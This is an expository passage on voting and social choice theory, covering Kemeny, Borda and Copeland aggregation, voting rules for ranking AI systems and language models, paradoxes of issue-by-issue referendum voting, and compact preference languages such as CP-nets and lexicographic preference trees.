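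But if the friends only want to know which restaurant is nearest, they should add up the probabilities of all the rankings that put it first. Suppose all six rankings were equally likely beforehand. If p is 0.7, a is nearest with a probability of 62 per cent and b with 37 per cent. If p is 0.55, b leads by 44 per cent to 40, although a, b, c is still the most likely ranking. The two rankings with b on top have 5 and 6 disagreements with the votes, while those with a on top have 4 and 9. When voters are unreliable, b's two fairly good rankings are together more probable than a's best one and poor one. Brandt and colleagues show more generally that as p approaches 1/2, the alternative most likely to be the best is always a Borda winner, and as p approaches 1, it is always at the top of a Kemeny ranking.

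The statistical argument for Kemeny's rule also depends on the kind of mistakes people make. A friend is more likely to confuse two restaurants on the same street than two at opposite ends of town. Michel Truchon showed in 2008 that the Borda ranking is the best estimate if the chance of a correct comparison rises exponentially with the distance between two alternatives in the true ranking. Every rule that assigns fixed points to each position gives the best estimate under some model of voters' errors.

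### Mistakes or disagreements?

It also assumes that there is a truth to estimate. If there is, more voters help. When 101 people choose between two alternatives and each is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, so those in the minority have good reason to accept the result. But if the friends are deciding where to eat, a friend who hates the chosen restaurant hasn't made a mistake, and adding more voters won't change that friend's preference.

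Rankings of language models can involve both mistakes and real disagreements. On the LMArena website, users compare the responses of two models, and the site estimates a single quality score for each model from millions of these judgments. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) objects that there may be no single quality to estimate, because users want different things from a model, such as more or less warmth. The paper describes two imaginary groups of users who rank six models quite differently. Both groups split in the same proportions on every pair of models, so the site's method would produce the same ranking for each group.

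Borda, Copeland and Kemeny use only the pairwise counts N(x, y), so they give the same result for any two sets of rankings with the same counts. For example, two voters with opposite rankings split one to one on every pair, whether their favourites are a and c or b and c. These counts are often enough for estimating a truth, but they can hide which alternatives people want.

### Finding the Kemeny ranking

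A computer can calculate Borda and Copeland scores quickly, but finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, even with only four voters. (With two voters, either voter's ballot is a Kemeny ranking.) The difficulty comes from cycles in the majority comparisons. If the comparisons form a ranking, that is the Kemeny ranking. Otherwise, any ranking must overrule at least one majority in each cycle, and overruling one majority may break several cycles. Finding the set of majorities to overrule that has the smallest total margin of victory is a well-known hard problem.

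Finding the best ranking of m alternatives by trying every one means checking m! rankings. A better method relies on the best ranking of any set being some alternative followed by the best ranking of the others. A program can therefore start with single alternatives and work up to larger sets, storing the best ranking of each. There are only 2^m sets, so for 16 alternatives the program handles 65,536 sets instead of about 21 trillion rankings.

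Some fast methods also come close to the optimum. The simplest picks the voter's ballot with the smallest total distance to all the ballots and uses it as the group's ranking. Its total is never more than twice that of the Kemeny ranking. Let C be the Kemeny ranking's total distance to the n ballots, and let d be its distance to one particular ballot. The distance from that ballot to any other is at most d plus the other ballot's distance to the Kemeny ranking. Summing over all n ballots gives a total of at most n × d + C. The average of d over the voters is C/n, so the ballots' totals average at most 2C, and at least one ballot's total must be no higher than the average. In the five-voter election, the two kinds of ballots have totals of 4 and 6, and the optimum is 4.

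More elaborate algorithms guarantee a Kemeny cost of at most 11/7 or 4/3 times the optimum. Others can get as close to the optimum as we like, but their running time grows so fast that they are only of theoretical interest. Sorting by Borda score guarantees only a cost of at most five times the optimum. These are worst-case guarantees, and typical results can be much better. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) found that Copeland's ranking tends to have a lower Kemeny cost than the ranking by Borda score.

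Exact solvers first settle whatever parts of the ranking they can. If every alternative in some set beats every alternative outside it, then every Kemeny ranking places that set above the rest, and the solver can rank the two parts separately. In the five-voter election, a and b both beat c, so c must come last. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* (2025) adds ways of fixing the order of individual pairs and uses integer programming, a general technique for optimising over whole-number variables, for the rest. Together, these methods can solve problems with up to about a thousand alternatives.

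That is a lot of candidates for an election, but ten yes-or-no issues already produce about as many outcomes. Even at that size, the solver would need each voter to rank every outcome, which no voter could do.

### Ranking AI systems

Computer scientists first became interested in these rules because of search engines. According to *ArrowFlow* (2026), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2001 to merge the results of several search engines into one list, using methods based on the swap distance. The search engines are the voters and the web pages are the alternatives. There are few voters in this setting, but four are enough to make Kemeny's rule NP-hard.

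More recently, researchers have used voting rules to rank AI systems. Developers test their systems on many tasks and often average the scores, but scores from different tasks may not be comparable. In one set of results for Atari video games, every system scored below −10,000 in a skiing game, far outside the range of the other games. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) proposed Voting-as-Evaluation, which treats each task as a voter that ranks the systems by their scores on that task. They tried nine voting rules on eight game-playing systems and 54 Atari games. No two games produced the same ranking, yet all nine rules put a system called Rainbow first. Only one system, A3C, changed its position relative to the others. It was best at many games and mediocre at others, so it came second under plurality but fifth under Borda and Copeland.

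The choice of rule may thus matter less than expected when some systems are clearly better than others. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest between language-model agents in which Copeland's rule, two other voting rules and the Elo system produced the same top three in one comparison.

Elo is a rating system from chess that many AI leaderboards have adopted. It gives each player i a rating r_i and predicts that i beats j with probability 1/(1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)), so a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91 per cent. We can apply it to the five-voter election by treating each voter's comparison of two alternatives as a game. Then b wins seven of its ten games and a wins six, so b gets the higher rating, although a is the Condorcet winner.

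Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, use this very election, with different letters, to introduce a rating system that avoids the problem. Soft Condorcet Optimization (SCO) is a smooth version of Kemeny's rule. When a voter prefers x to y, the Kemeny cost of a ranking goes up by 1 if y is above x and by 0 otherwise. SCO gives x and y ratings θ_x and θ_y and replaces this jump with

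1/(1 + e^((θ_x − θ_y)/τ)),

where τ controls how gradual the change is. The value is close to 0 if x has a much higher rating than y, 1/2 if they are equal, and close to 1 if x is far below y. A computer can then reduce the total cost by adjusting the ratings in many small steps. The best possible ratings always give a Condorcet winner the maximum rating, but this step-by-step search may get stuck before finding them.

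In practice, SCO usually comes close to the Kemeny ranking. On 865 real and textbook profiles with at most ten alternatives, the two rankings differed on an average of 0 to 4.3 per cent of pairs, depending on the number of alternatives. For larger profiles, Lanctot and colleagues checked only whether SCO put the Condorcet winner first. It did so at least 92 per cent of the time in every size group up to 500 alternatives, but only 56 per cent of the time above that.

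They also tested SCO on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, played by 52,958 people. After training on most of the games, SCO predicted the order of the players in 3,000 others. At its best point in training, it got an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players in each game wrong, compared with 8.34 for both Elo and Copeland. Random guessing would get 10.5 wrong, so all three are weak predictors and SCO's advantage is small.

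SCO isn't always needed. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used it to rank 16 algorithms, with games as voters, because there are too many possible rankings to search. But the method that stores the best ranking of each set of algorithms could have found the exact Kemeny ranking.

All these tests start from a fixed collection of results, and collecting results can be expensive. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, compared methods that update their ranking after every new result. In each of 10,000 rounds, a method saw the noisy scores of two systems on one task. The table shows the average share of pairs in the wrong order over all rounds, first for artificial data with eight systems and 50 tasks, and then for eight players of 57 Atari games:

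| Method | Artificial data | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Elo | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| SCO | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| A sampling method based on Kemeny's rule | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging was the best method on the artificial data and by far the worst on Atari, even though the researchers had rescaled each game's scores to a common range. SCO's win on Atari is less impressive than it looks because SCO is designed to approximate the Kemeny ranking, which the researchers used as the correct answer. They did so because Atari, unlike the artificial data, has no true ranking.

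The voters can also be different ways of measuring performance. For example, *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) used Kemeny's rule to choose the best model for extracting information from medical reports, with both metrics and use cases as voters. Metrics such as accuracy and speed often pull in different directions, so cycles are a real possibility. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found this one in the results of three older language models on a logic exam:

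| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If faster and shorter answers are better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the exam's 57 subjects. Borda's rule avoids cycles, but in 44 subjects they could reverse its ranking of two models by adding another. In world history, adding the weak but fairly fast Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

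They found these cases by searching for them, so the numbers don't show how common the problem is. When they examined 198,702 profiles, most with only a few models, majority comparison produced a consistent ranking in 94 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for random rankings. But four of their six metrics were slightly different measures of accuracy. Majority comparison always produced a consistent ranking when the voters were three accuracy metrics, but did so only 81 per cent of the time when they were one accuracy metric, time and length.

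Gordienko and colleagues therefore advise benchmark designers to check the majority comparisons before choosing a rule. If the majority comparisons form a ranking, it is also the Kemeny ranking, and the designers can publish it. If not, they can report the Condorcet winner, if one exists. If there is none, they can report the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside the group. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks, 40 had a full majority ranking and another 21 had a Condorcet winner. Reporting this group gave a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19.

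## What goes wrong when a group votes on each issue separately?

Since voters can't rank every combination, most groups use simultaneous voting and let a majority decide each issue. Three voters and three yes-or-no issues are enough to get this method into trouble. Let 1 stand for yes and 0 for no, so that 110 means yes to the first two issues and no to the third:

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 |
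|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every issue passes by two votes to one, so the result is 111, which nobody voted for. In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) use the title phrase for cases in which the winning combination has the fewest votes or ties for the fewest. With four issues, the winner can be the opposite of the most popular ballot. Suppose 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111 get two votes each and 0000 gets three. Each issue passes by six votes to five, so 1111 wins without a single vote.

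Brams and colleagues show that simultaneous voting is equivalent to a points system for combinations. Each ballot gives a combination one point for every issue on which they agree and subtracts one for every issue on which they differ. In the three-voter example, 111 gets one point from each ballot, for a total of 3. The combination 110 gets 3 points from its own supporter but loses one from each of the other two ballots, for a total of 1. So 111 is a compromise that gives each voter their choice on two of the three issues. Whether it is a good compromise depends on how much each voter cares about the issue they lost, which the ballots don't record.

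### Los Angeles, 1990

In November 1990, Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions. Brams and colleagues examined about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County, where 11 of the propositions won a majority. Nobody had voted for the winning combination. This isn't surprising, since there are 268 million ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions. The most common ballot, with 1.75 per cent of the total, abstained on every proposition, and the next, with 1.72 per cent, said no to all of them. The ballot that followed the recommendations of the *Los Angeles Times* came fifth, with 0.29 per cent.

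A smaller group of questions is a fairer test. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, looked at three of the propositions, which would have borrowed money for redwood forests (130), water projects (148) and parks (149). In the county, 130 and 149 passed and 148 narrowly failed. The voters who answered all three questions chose these combinations:

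| Forests | Water | Parks | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 430,807 |
| no | no | no | 422,916 |
| yes | no | no | 129,729 |
| no | yes | yes | 128,153 |
| **yes** | **no** | **yes** | **99,176** |
| no | yes | no | 64,102 |
| no | no | yes | 54,629 |
| yes | yes | no | 49,604 |

The winning combination, in bold, came fifth out of eight, with under 6 per cent of the ballots. Brams and colleagues call it a dubious compromise, but we can't tell from the ballots whether it was. If each voter simply wanted to get their way on as many propositions as possible, the winner would beat three yeses in a head-to-head vote, because more people voted against the water bonds than for them. It would also beat three noes, because 562,487 people voted yes on both forests and parks and only 497,587 voted no on both. The result looks bad only if many voters saw the three propositions as a package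 and thought passing part of it was worse than passing all or none of it.

Legislatures get similar results. In 1993, the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18 per cent of its members voted for both.

### The pool and the tennis court

Voters who do see the issues as a package have a more basic problem, which is that they don't know how to vote. Chevaleyre and colleagues give the example of a town with five voters that has to decide whether to build a swimming pool and whether to build a tennis court:

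| Voters | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | pool only | court only | neither | both |
| 3 and 4 | court only | pool only | neither | both |
| 5 | both | pool only | court only | neither |

Whether voter 1 wants a pool depends on whether the town builds the court. Without the court, adding a pool changes the outcome from voter 1's third choice to the first. With the court, it changes the outcome from the second choice to the last. Voter 1 has to give a single answer about the pool on the ballot, and either answer could be wrong. Voter 1 has the same difficulty with the court, and voters 2, 3 and 4 have it with both questions. Only voter 5 can safely vote yes on both.

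According to Chevaleyre and colleagues, experiments suggest that most people in this position vote optimistically, that is, for each part of their favourite combination. Voters 1, 2 and 5 then vote for the pool, and voters 3, 4 and 5 vote for the court. The town builds both, which is the worst outcome for everyone except voter 5.

If voters 1 to 4 are pessimistic and assume on each question that the town will build the other facility, they vote no on both and the town builds nothing, though all five voters would rather have just the pool. "Pool only" is the Condorcet winner, since it beats "court only" by three to two, "both" by four to one and "neither" by five to zero. If the town voted on the pool first and announced the result, everyone would know how to vote on the court, but they would still have to vote on the pool without knowing whether the court would be built.

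### What separability repairs

Voter 5 has no trouble because voter 5's preference is separable. Formally, a preference is separable if the following holds for every issue, any two values x and y of that issue, and any two ways r and s of settling all the other issues:

(x, r) is better than (y, r) if and only if (x, s) is better than (y, s).

Voter 1's preference fails this test when x is "pool", y is "no pool", r is "no court" and s is "court".

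A voter with separable preferences can answer each question without guessing the other results, and will never regret an answer after learning them. If all voters have such preferences, the group also cannot end up with an outcome that everyone ranks last, because at least one voter is on the winning side of some issue and would like the outcome less if that issue had gone the other way.

Separability also ensures that simultaneous voting finds the Condorcet winner if there is one, as Joseph Kadane showed in 1972. Suppose the issues are binary, the number of voters is odd, and an outcome differs from the majority's choice on at least one issue. Switching one such issue to the majority's choice gives an outcome that a majority prefers, so the original outcome isn't a Condorcet winner. The only possible Condorcet winner is therefore the outcome that follows the majority on every issue.

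But few of the possible rankings are separable. Brams and colleagues count 8 out of 24 for two binary issues and 384 out of 40,320 for three, which is less than 1 per cent. With four issues, the share is about one in 780,000. Real preferences are not random rankings, and people may well have separable preferences about unrelated questions, but the questions on one ballot are often related. Someone who wants both longer prison sentences and more prisons may prefer no change to longer sentences in overcrowded prisons. Someone who wants to limit spending may want either of two projects but not both.

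### When everyone prefers a different outcome

Even if all preferences are separable, simultaneous voting can choose an outcome that is worse for every voter than some other outcome. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, show how this happens with three voters and three issues. The following rankings, from best to worst, are an example:

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
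|---|---|---|
| 111 | 100 | 010 |
| 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 101 | 101 | 000 |
| **001** | **001** | **001** |
| **110** | **110** | **110** |
| 010 | 010 | 111 |
| 100 | 111 | 100 |
| 000 | 011 | 101 |

Voter 1 always wants 1 on all three issues, voter 2 always wants 1, 0 and 0, and voter 3 always wants 0, 1 and 0. The majority chooses 1, 1 and 0, so 110 wins, even though all three voters rank 001 just above 110.

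Voter 1 cares most about issue 3, voter 2 about issue 2 and voter 3 about issue 1. The winner, 110, gives each voter what they want on two issues but not on the one they care about most. The opposite outcome, 001, gives each voter what they want only on that one. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 on issue 3 turns these ballots into the ones from the start of this section, with favourites 110, 101 and 011. The winner is then 111, and everyone prefers 000 to it.

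Özkal-Sanver and Sanver proved that a method that decides issues separately is guaranteed to avoid Pareto-dominated outcomes only if it always picks a combination that somebody voted for. If the winning combination is somebody's favourite, it can't be Pareto-dominated, because that voter prefers it to everything else. If it is nobody's favourite, every voter disagrees with it on at least one issue. Suppose each voter cares most about an issue on which they disagree with it. Then they all prefer the opposite combination, and their preferences can still be separable.

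With two yes-or-no issues and an odd number of voters, majority voting on each issue never picks an outcome that every voter likes less than some other outcome. More than half the voters win on each issue, so at least one voter wins on both and gets their favorite outcome. But Özkal-Sanver and Sanver showed that with three or more issues, or an even number of voters, no method of voting on each issue separately can guarantee this while treating all voters alike and using the same rule for every issue.

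Perhaps a method could succeed by giving some voters more weight, or by using different rules for different issues. Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, proved that this doesn't help either. They consider elections for several offices, but their theorem applies equally to other issues. Suppose that voters can have any separable preferences, and that the result on each issue depends only on how the voters rank the values of that issue. Suppose also that there are either

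- at least three issues, each with at least two possible values, or
- at least two issues, one of which has at least three possible values.

Then the only method that never chooses a Pareto-dominated outcome is a dictatorship, in which the same voter decides every issue.

The proof for three or more issues starts by finding a pivotal voter for each issue. Take two values of an issue, a and b. If everyone's favourite is a, the method has to choose a, since otherwise everyone would want to change the result. If the voters then switch their favourite to b in order, one at a time, the method has to choose b once everyone has switched, so the pivotal voter is the one whose switch changes the result from a to b.

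The same voter, k, must be pivotal on every issue, or the method can choose one outcome when every voter prefers another. Suppose voter 2 is pivotal on issue 1 and voter 5 on issue 2. Voters 1 and 2 favour b on both issues, and everyone else favours a on both. The method then chooses b on issue 1 and a on issue 2, so every voter wins one issue and loses the other. If voters 1 and 2 care more about issue 2, and the others care more about issue 1, they would all prefer a on issue 1 and b on issue 2.

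It remains to show that k is a dictator. Suppose the method goes against k's favourite on issue 3 in some profile. Let the voters before k favour b on issues 1 and 2, the voters after k favour a on both, and k favour a on issue 1 and b on issue 2. Since k is pivotal, a wins issue 1 and b wins issue 2, so k wins both issues and each of the others wins one. If we reverse both results, k loses both, and each of the others wins the issue they lost before. Now suppose k cares most about issue 3, and the others care more about the issue they would win after the reversal than about the other two. Then everyone would accept the reversal in exchange for k's favourite on issue 3, so the original outcome is Pareto-dominated.

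Benoît and Kornhauser concede that an election with millions of voters is unlikely to produce a Pareto-dominated outcome, because one dissenting voter is enough to prevent it. But the outcome can still be poor. In one of their examples, four groups of voters with separable preferences fill two offices, each with three candidates. Separate plurality votes elect a pair that every voter ranks seventh out of nine, even though there is another pair that every voter ranks fourth or higher.

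### Voters who count agreements

The failures in the previous section occur only when voters care most about different issues. Suppose instead that every voter considers all issues equally important, and so ranks outcomes by the number of issues on which they get their way. Majority voting on each issue then maximizes the total number of agreements between the voters and the outcome. If every voter preferred another outcome, each would agree with it on more issues, so its total would be larger, which is impossible. Simultaneous voting therefore never chooses a Pareto-dominated outcome for these voters.

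This assumption can be relaxed only slightly. *Pareto efficiency in multiple referendum* (2012) identifies, under a mild condition, the largest set of separable preferences for which issue-by-issue majorities are always efficient. In this set, voters can freely rank outcomes that match their preferred positions on the same number of issues, but they never prefer an outcome that matches on fewer. Such preferences make up a negligible share of separable preferences when there are many issues.

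Even when the outcome isn't Pareto-dominated, a majority may still be unhappy with it. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, give this example:

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | no | no |
| Voter 2 | no | yes | no |
| Voter 3 | no | no | yes |
| Voters 4 and 5 | yes | yes | yes |

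Each issue passes by three votes to two, yet voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two of the three issues. If the group voted on the whole result, these three voters would reject it, and they would prefer the result with all three decisions reversed. This is Anscombe's paradox, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976.

In a two-party election with the same voters, a party that promises no on everything beats one that promises yes on everything by three to two, although a majority disagrees with the winner on every issue. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces the name for this conflict, the Ostrogorski paradox, to a 1976 article by Rae and Daudt. Baharav and colleagues use the name more broadly, for any case in which the issue-by-issue winner loses a head-to-head vote against another combination.

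In the five-voter example, no combination beats all the others. Three noes beat three yeses but lose to "yes, no, no", which loses to "yes, yes, no", which loses to three yeses, each time by three to two. This is a Condorcet cycle, even though the voters have separable preferences and agree that all issues are equally important.

Baharav and colleagues proved that it is co-NP-hard to check whether the group's result would survive a head-to-head vote against every other combination, even with equally important issues and an odd number of voters. This means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. The proof starts from another hard problem, deciding whether n voters would all prefer some other combination to yes on everything. If all n reject the same issue, the answer is clearly yes, so assume that at least one of them wants yes on each issue. Now add n − 1 voters who want yes on everything.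 Every issue then has a majority for yes. The new voters oppose any other combination, so it can win only if all n original voters prefer it. A fast way to check whether any combination beats the result would therefore also solve the original problem.

Baharav and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because opponents of the result would also struggle to find a combination that beats it. But the reassurance is limited, because a computer can easily try all 16,384 combinations for 14 propositions.

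Anscombe's paradox, in which more than half the voters disagree with the result on more than half the issues, can't occur if the winning side averages at least three quarters of the votes across the issues. This is because the paradox requires more than a quarter of all individual votes to be on the losing side. According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), the paradox also can't occur if every pair of voters disagrees on fewer than about 41 per cent of the issues.

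Another safe case resembles single-peaked preferences. Suppose that, after rewording some issues so that yes becomes no, the issues can be lined up so that each voter's yeses form an unbroken block at one end. The issue-by-issue winner is then always a Condorcet winner. Baharav and colleagues found an algorithm that checks this condition in time proportional to the number of answers, but large sets of random answers almost never satisfy it.

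If none of these conditions holds, the group can look for a compromise that has majority support and stays as close as possible to the issue-by-issue result. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) studied how much the compromise may have to differ from that result. When issues are equally important, some combination always agrees with the result on more than half the issues and has at least as many supporters as opponents. In the five-voter example, the group only needs to reject issue 3, because four of the five voters agree with "yes, yes, no" on at least two issues.

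Baharav and colleagues studied votes in which some issues are more important than others. If all voters give the issues the same weights, there is still a compromise that agrees with the issue-by-issue result on issues that carry more than half the total weight. If voters have their own weights, this guarantee disappears. Even with only two different sets of weights, every combination with majority support can be arbitrarily far from the issue-by-issue result. The three-quarters rule still prevents Anscombe's paradox when voters' weights differ, provided that each answer counts in proportion to the weight the voter gives the issue. To apply the rule, the group would have to ask voters how much they care about each issue as well as what they want.

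## How can a preference over a million outcomes be written down?

A compact preference language lets voters express preferences that link several issues without having to rank every combination. It consists of a set of permitted statements and a rule that turns any collection of them into a preference over all outcomes.

A ballot that can hold any ranking of the million outcomes of 20 yes-or-no issues needs about 19.5 million bits in any language. Fewer than one ranking in 500 can have a description even ten bits shorter, because there are so few shorter strings of bits. Compact languages are useful only because people's preferences have more structure than a random ranking.

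In auctions of several goods, bidding languages differ in which preferences they can express and how many bids they need. Chevaleyre and colleagues describe a bidder who offers $2 for a, $2 for b, $3 for c, and $5 for a and b together. In the OR language, a set of goods is worth the highest total that the bidder's non-overlapping bids can reach, so all three goods are worth $8. With those bids in place, the bidder can't offer only $7 for all three. In the XOR language, only one bid can count, so the bidder can put a separate price on every set. But someone who values each of 20 goods at $1 needs 20 bids in the OR language and more than a million in the XOR language.

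So the XOR language is more expressive, while the OR language is more succinct for this bidder. One language is at least as succinct as another if it can express everything the other can with at most a polynomial increase in length.

### CP-nets

Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, are the best-known compact language for preferences without numbers. Suppose Anna's dinner now includes a dessert, either fruit or cheese. The following tables have the same structure as an example by Chevaleyre and colleagues:

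| Issue | Depends on | Anna's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | nothing | fish over meat |
| Wine | main course | with fish, white over red; with meat, red over white |
| Dessert | main course, wine | after meat with red wine, cheese over fruit; otherwise fruit over cheese |

A CP-net consists of these tables and a graph. The graph has an arrow to each issue from every issue it depends on, and we call those issues its parents. Here, arrows run from the main course to the wine, and from both of them to the dessert. Each issue's table has one row for every combination of its parents' values.

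A missing arrow also carries information. No arrow runs from dessert to wine because Anna's choice of wine doesn't depend on the dessert once she knows the main course. Formally, an issue X is conditionally independent of a set of issues Y given the remaining issues Z if, for any values x and x′ of X, any two ways y and y′ of settling Y, and any way z of settling Z,

(x, y, z) is better than (x′, y, z) if and only if (x, y′, z) is better than (x′, y′, z).

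In a CP-net, the preference on each issue depends only on the values of its parents. A separable preference is the special case in which the graph has no arrows.

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, interpret each row as a comparison with all else equal. "Fish over meat" doesn't mean that every dinner with fish is better than every dinner with meat. It means that fish is better than meat if the wine and dessert stay the same. There are four combinations of wine and dessert, so this row gives four comparisons. The wine and dessert tables give four each, which makes twelve. Linking them by transitivity produces this order, from best to worst:

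1. fish, white, fruit
2. fish, white, cheese *and* fish, red, fruit (in no particular order)
3. fish, red, cheese
4. meat, red, cheese
5. meat, red, fruit
6. meat, white, fruit
7. meat, white, cheese

The tables settle 27 of the 28 pairs. The remaining pair is a choice between the wrong dessert and the wrong wine, and Anna hasn't told us which bothers her more, so the tables give only a partial order.

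The tables can also imply more than a person meant. "Fish, red, cheese" goes against Anna's preferences on both wine and dessert, while "meat, red, cheese" goes against only her preference on the main course. But the two dinners differ only in the main course, so the tables imply that the one with fish is better. In a CP-net, a parent always has this priority over the issues that depend on it.

CP-nets can be very short. If each of 20 yes-or-no issues has at most two parents and the graph has no cycle, the tables have at most 75 rows in total. But if one issue depends on all 19 others, its table alone has 524,288 rows, even when the preference is simple. Suppose Anna wants champagne if 19 other things all go well, and water otherwise. General conditional statements can express this with only 20 statements, one for champagne and 19 for water. Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation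 Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, use a preference of this form to show that CP-nets are less succinct than general conditional statements.

### Finding the best outcome is easy, comparing two is not

If the graph has no cycle, a program can find the best outcome by choosing values for parents before the issues that depend on them, and picking the preferred value each time. For Anna, it picks fish, then white wine, then fruit. If the kitchen has no fish, it starts from meat and picks red wine and cheese. The procedure works because changing each issue of any dinner to its preferred value, in this order, never makes the dinner worse and always leads to the same dinner.

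Boutilier and colleagues call this a forward sweep, and its running time is proportional to the number of issues. They describe a program that uses it to lay out medical records on a screen. A physician states how each part of the record should be displayed, given how the other parts are displayed. When a viewer zooms in on a CT scan, the program keeps that choice and runs the sweep on the other parts, perhaps showing a summary of the notes instead of hiding them.

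Comparing two arbitrary outcomes can be much harder. To prove that one is better, a program has to get to it from the other through a series of improvements, each changing one issue. Suppose we want to know whether Anna prefers "fish, white, cheese" to "meat, white, fruit". Changing meat to fish gives her favourite dinner, which can't improve any further, so that is a dead end. The only proof goes through these dinners:

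meat, white, fruit → meat, red, fruit → meat, red, cheese → fish, red, cheese → fish, white, cheese.

Both dinners have white wine, but the proof has to switch to red and back. With more issues, a program may face many dead ends, and an issue may have to change back and forth many times.

How hard the search can get depends on the graph. Boutilier and colleagues proved the following for acyclic graphs with binary issues, and Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, settled the general case:

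| Graph | Comparing two outcomes |
|---|---|
| Each issue has at most one parent | time grows with the square of the number of issues |
| No cycle even if we ignore the arrows' directions | polynomial time, if the number of parents is limited |
| At most one directed path between any two issues | NP-complete |
| Any graph, including those with cycles | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers generally believe that its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The proof by Goldsmith and colleagues uses a link to automated planning, the search for a series of actions that leads to a goal. Each row of a table works like an action that is available only when the parents have the right values. Boutilier and colleagues left open whether the problem is in NP for acyclic graphs with many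 paths between issues. In these graphs, the shortest proof of an answer can be exponentially long, so a program can't always check the proof step by step in polynomial time.

Programs can still shorten the search. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) presents an algorithm that splits a comparison into comparisons on smaller CP-nets. Sometimes a single check is enough to reject a comparison.

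Some applications, such as listing a shop's products for a customer, don't need a proof that one outcome is better. They only have to avoid putting a worse outcome above a better one. For acyclic graphs, a program can do this quickly. It looks for an issue on which two outcomes differ while agreeing on everything above it in the graph, and puts the outcome with the preferred value on that issue first. In Anna's unsettled pair, that issue is the wine, so "fish, white, cheese" can go first without contradicting her tables, though she might disagree with that order.

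### When the graph has a cycle

Another of the friends, Ben, likes fish and meat equally, but he wants white wine with fish and red with meat. Boutilier and colleagues show that he would contradict himself if he copied Anna's wine table and declared himself indifferent about the main course. With all else equal, indifference means that fish with red is as good as meat with red, and that fish with white is as good as meat with white. The wine table makes fish with white better than fish with red, which is as good as meat with red. It also makes meat with red better than meat with white, which is as good as fish with white, so fish with white would have to be better than itself.

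Ben actually wants the wine and the main course to match. Goldsmith and colleagues express this with an arrow in each direction, so that he prefers white with fish and red with meat, but also fish with white and meat with red. These tables are consistent and leave the two matching dinners unordered. No acyclic CP-net gives the same preferences. However, the sweep now has no variable to start from, and other tables on the same graph can be inconsistent. If someone wanted the wine to suit the main course but the main course to clash with the wine, every dinner could be improved and the improvements would never end. Checking a CP-net for such contradictions is also PSPACE-complete.

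Ben could avoid the cycle by treating the main course and the wine as one issue with four values. That works for two issues, but merging ten yes-or-no issues would again require a list of 1,024 combinations.

### Lexicographic preference trees

People sometimes have clear priorities. Suppose a traveller is choosing a destination (city or mountains), accommodation (hotel or campsite) and a season (summer or winter). The destination matters most, and the traveller prefers the city. In the city, accommodation matters more than season, and the traveller prefers a hotel to a campsite and summer to winter. In the mountains, season matters more than accommodation, and the traveller prefers summer to winter. The traveller wants to camp there in summer and stay in a hotel in winter.

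A lexicographic preference tree, or LP-tree, represents such priorities. The most important issue is at the root, and each branch below it can have a different order of importance and different preferred values. To compare two outcomes, a program starts at the root and follows the branch on which they agree until it finds an issue on which they differ. That issue decides. Camping in the mountains in summer therefore beats staying in a mountain hotel in winter, because the season comes first there. The full ranking is:

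1. city, hotel, summer
2. city, hotel, winter
3. city, campsite, summer
4. city, campsite, winter
5. mountains, campsite, summer
6. mountains, hotel, summer
7. mountains, hotel, winter
8. mountains, campsite, winter

An LP-tree ranks every pair of outcomes, and it makes it easy to find the best outcome or compare any two. Anna could use one to settle her remaining pair by putting either wine or dessert first in the fish branch. But the traveller can't use this tree to express a compromise. It ranks a winter campsite in the city above every holiday in the mountains, however many advantages the mountain holiday has on less important issues.

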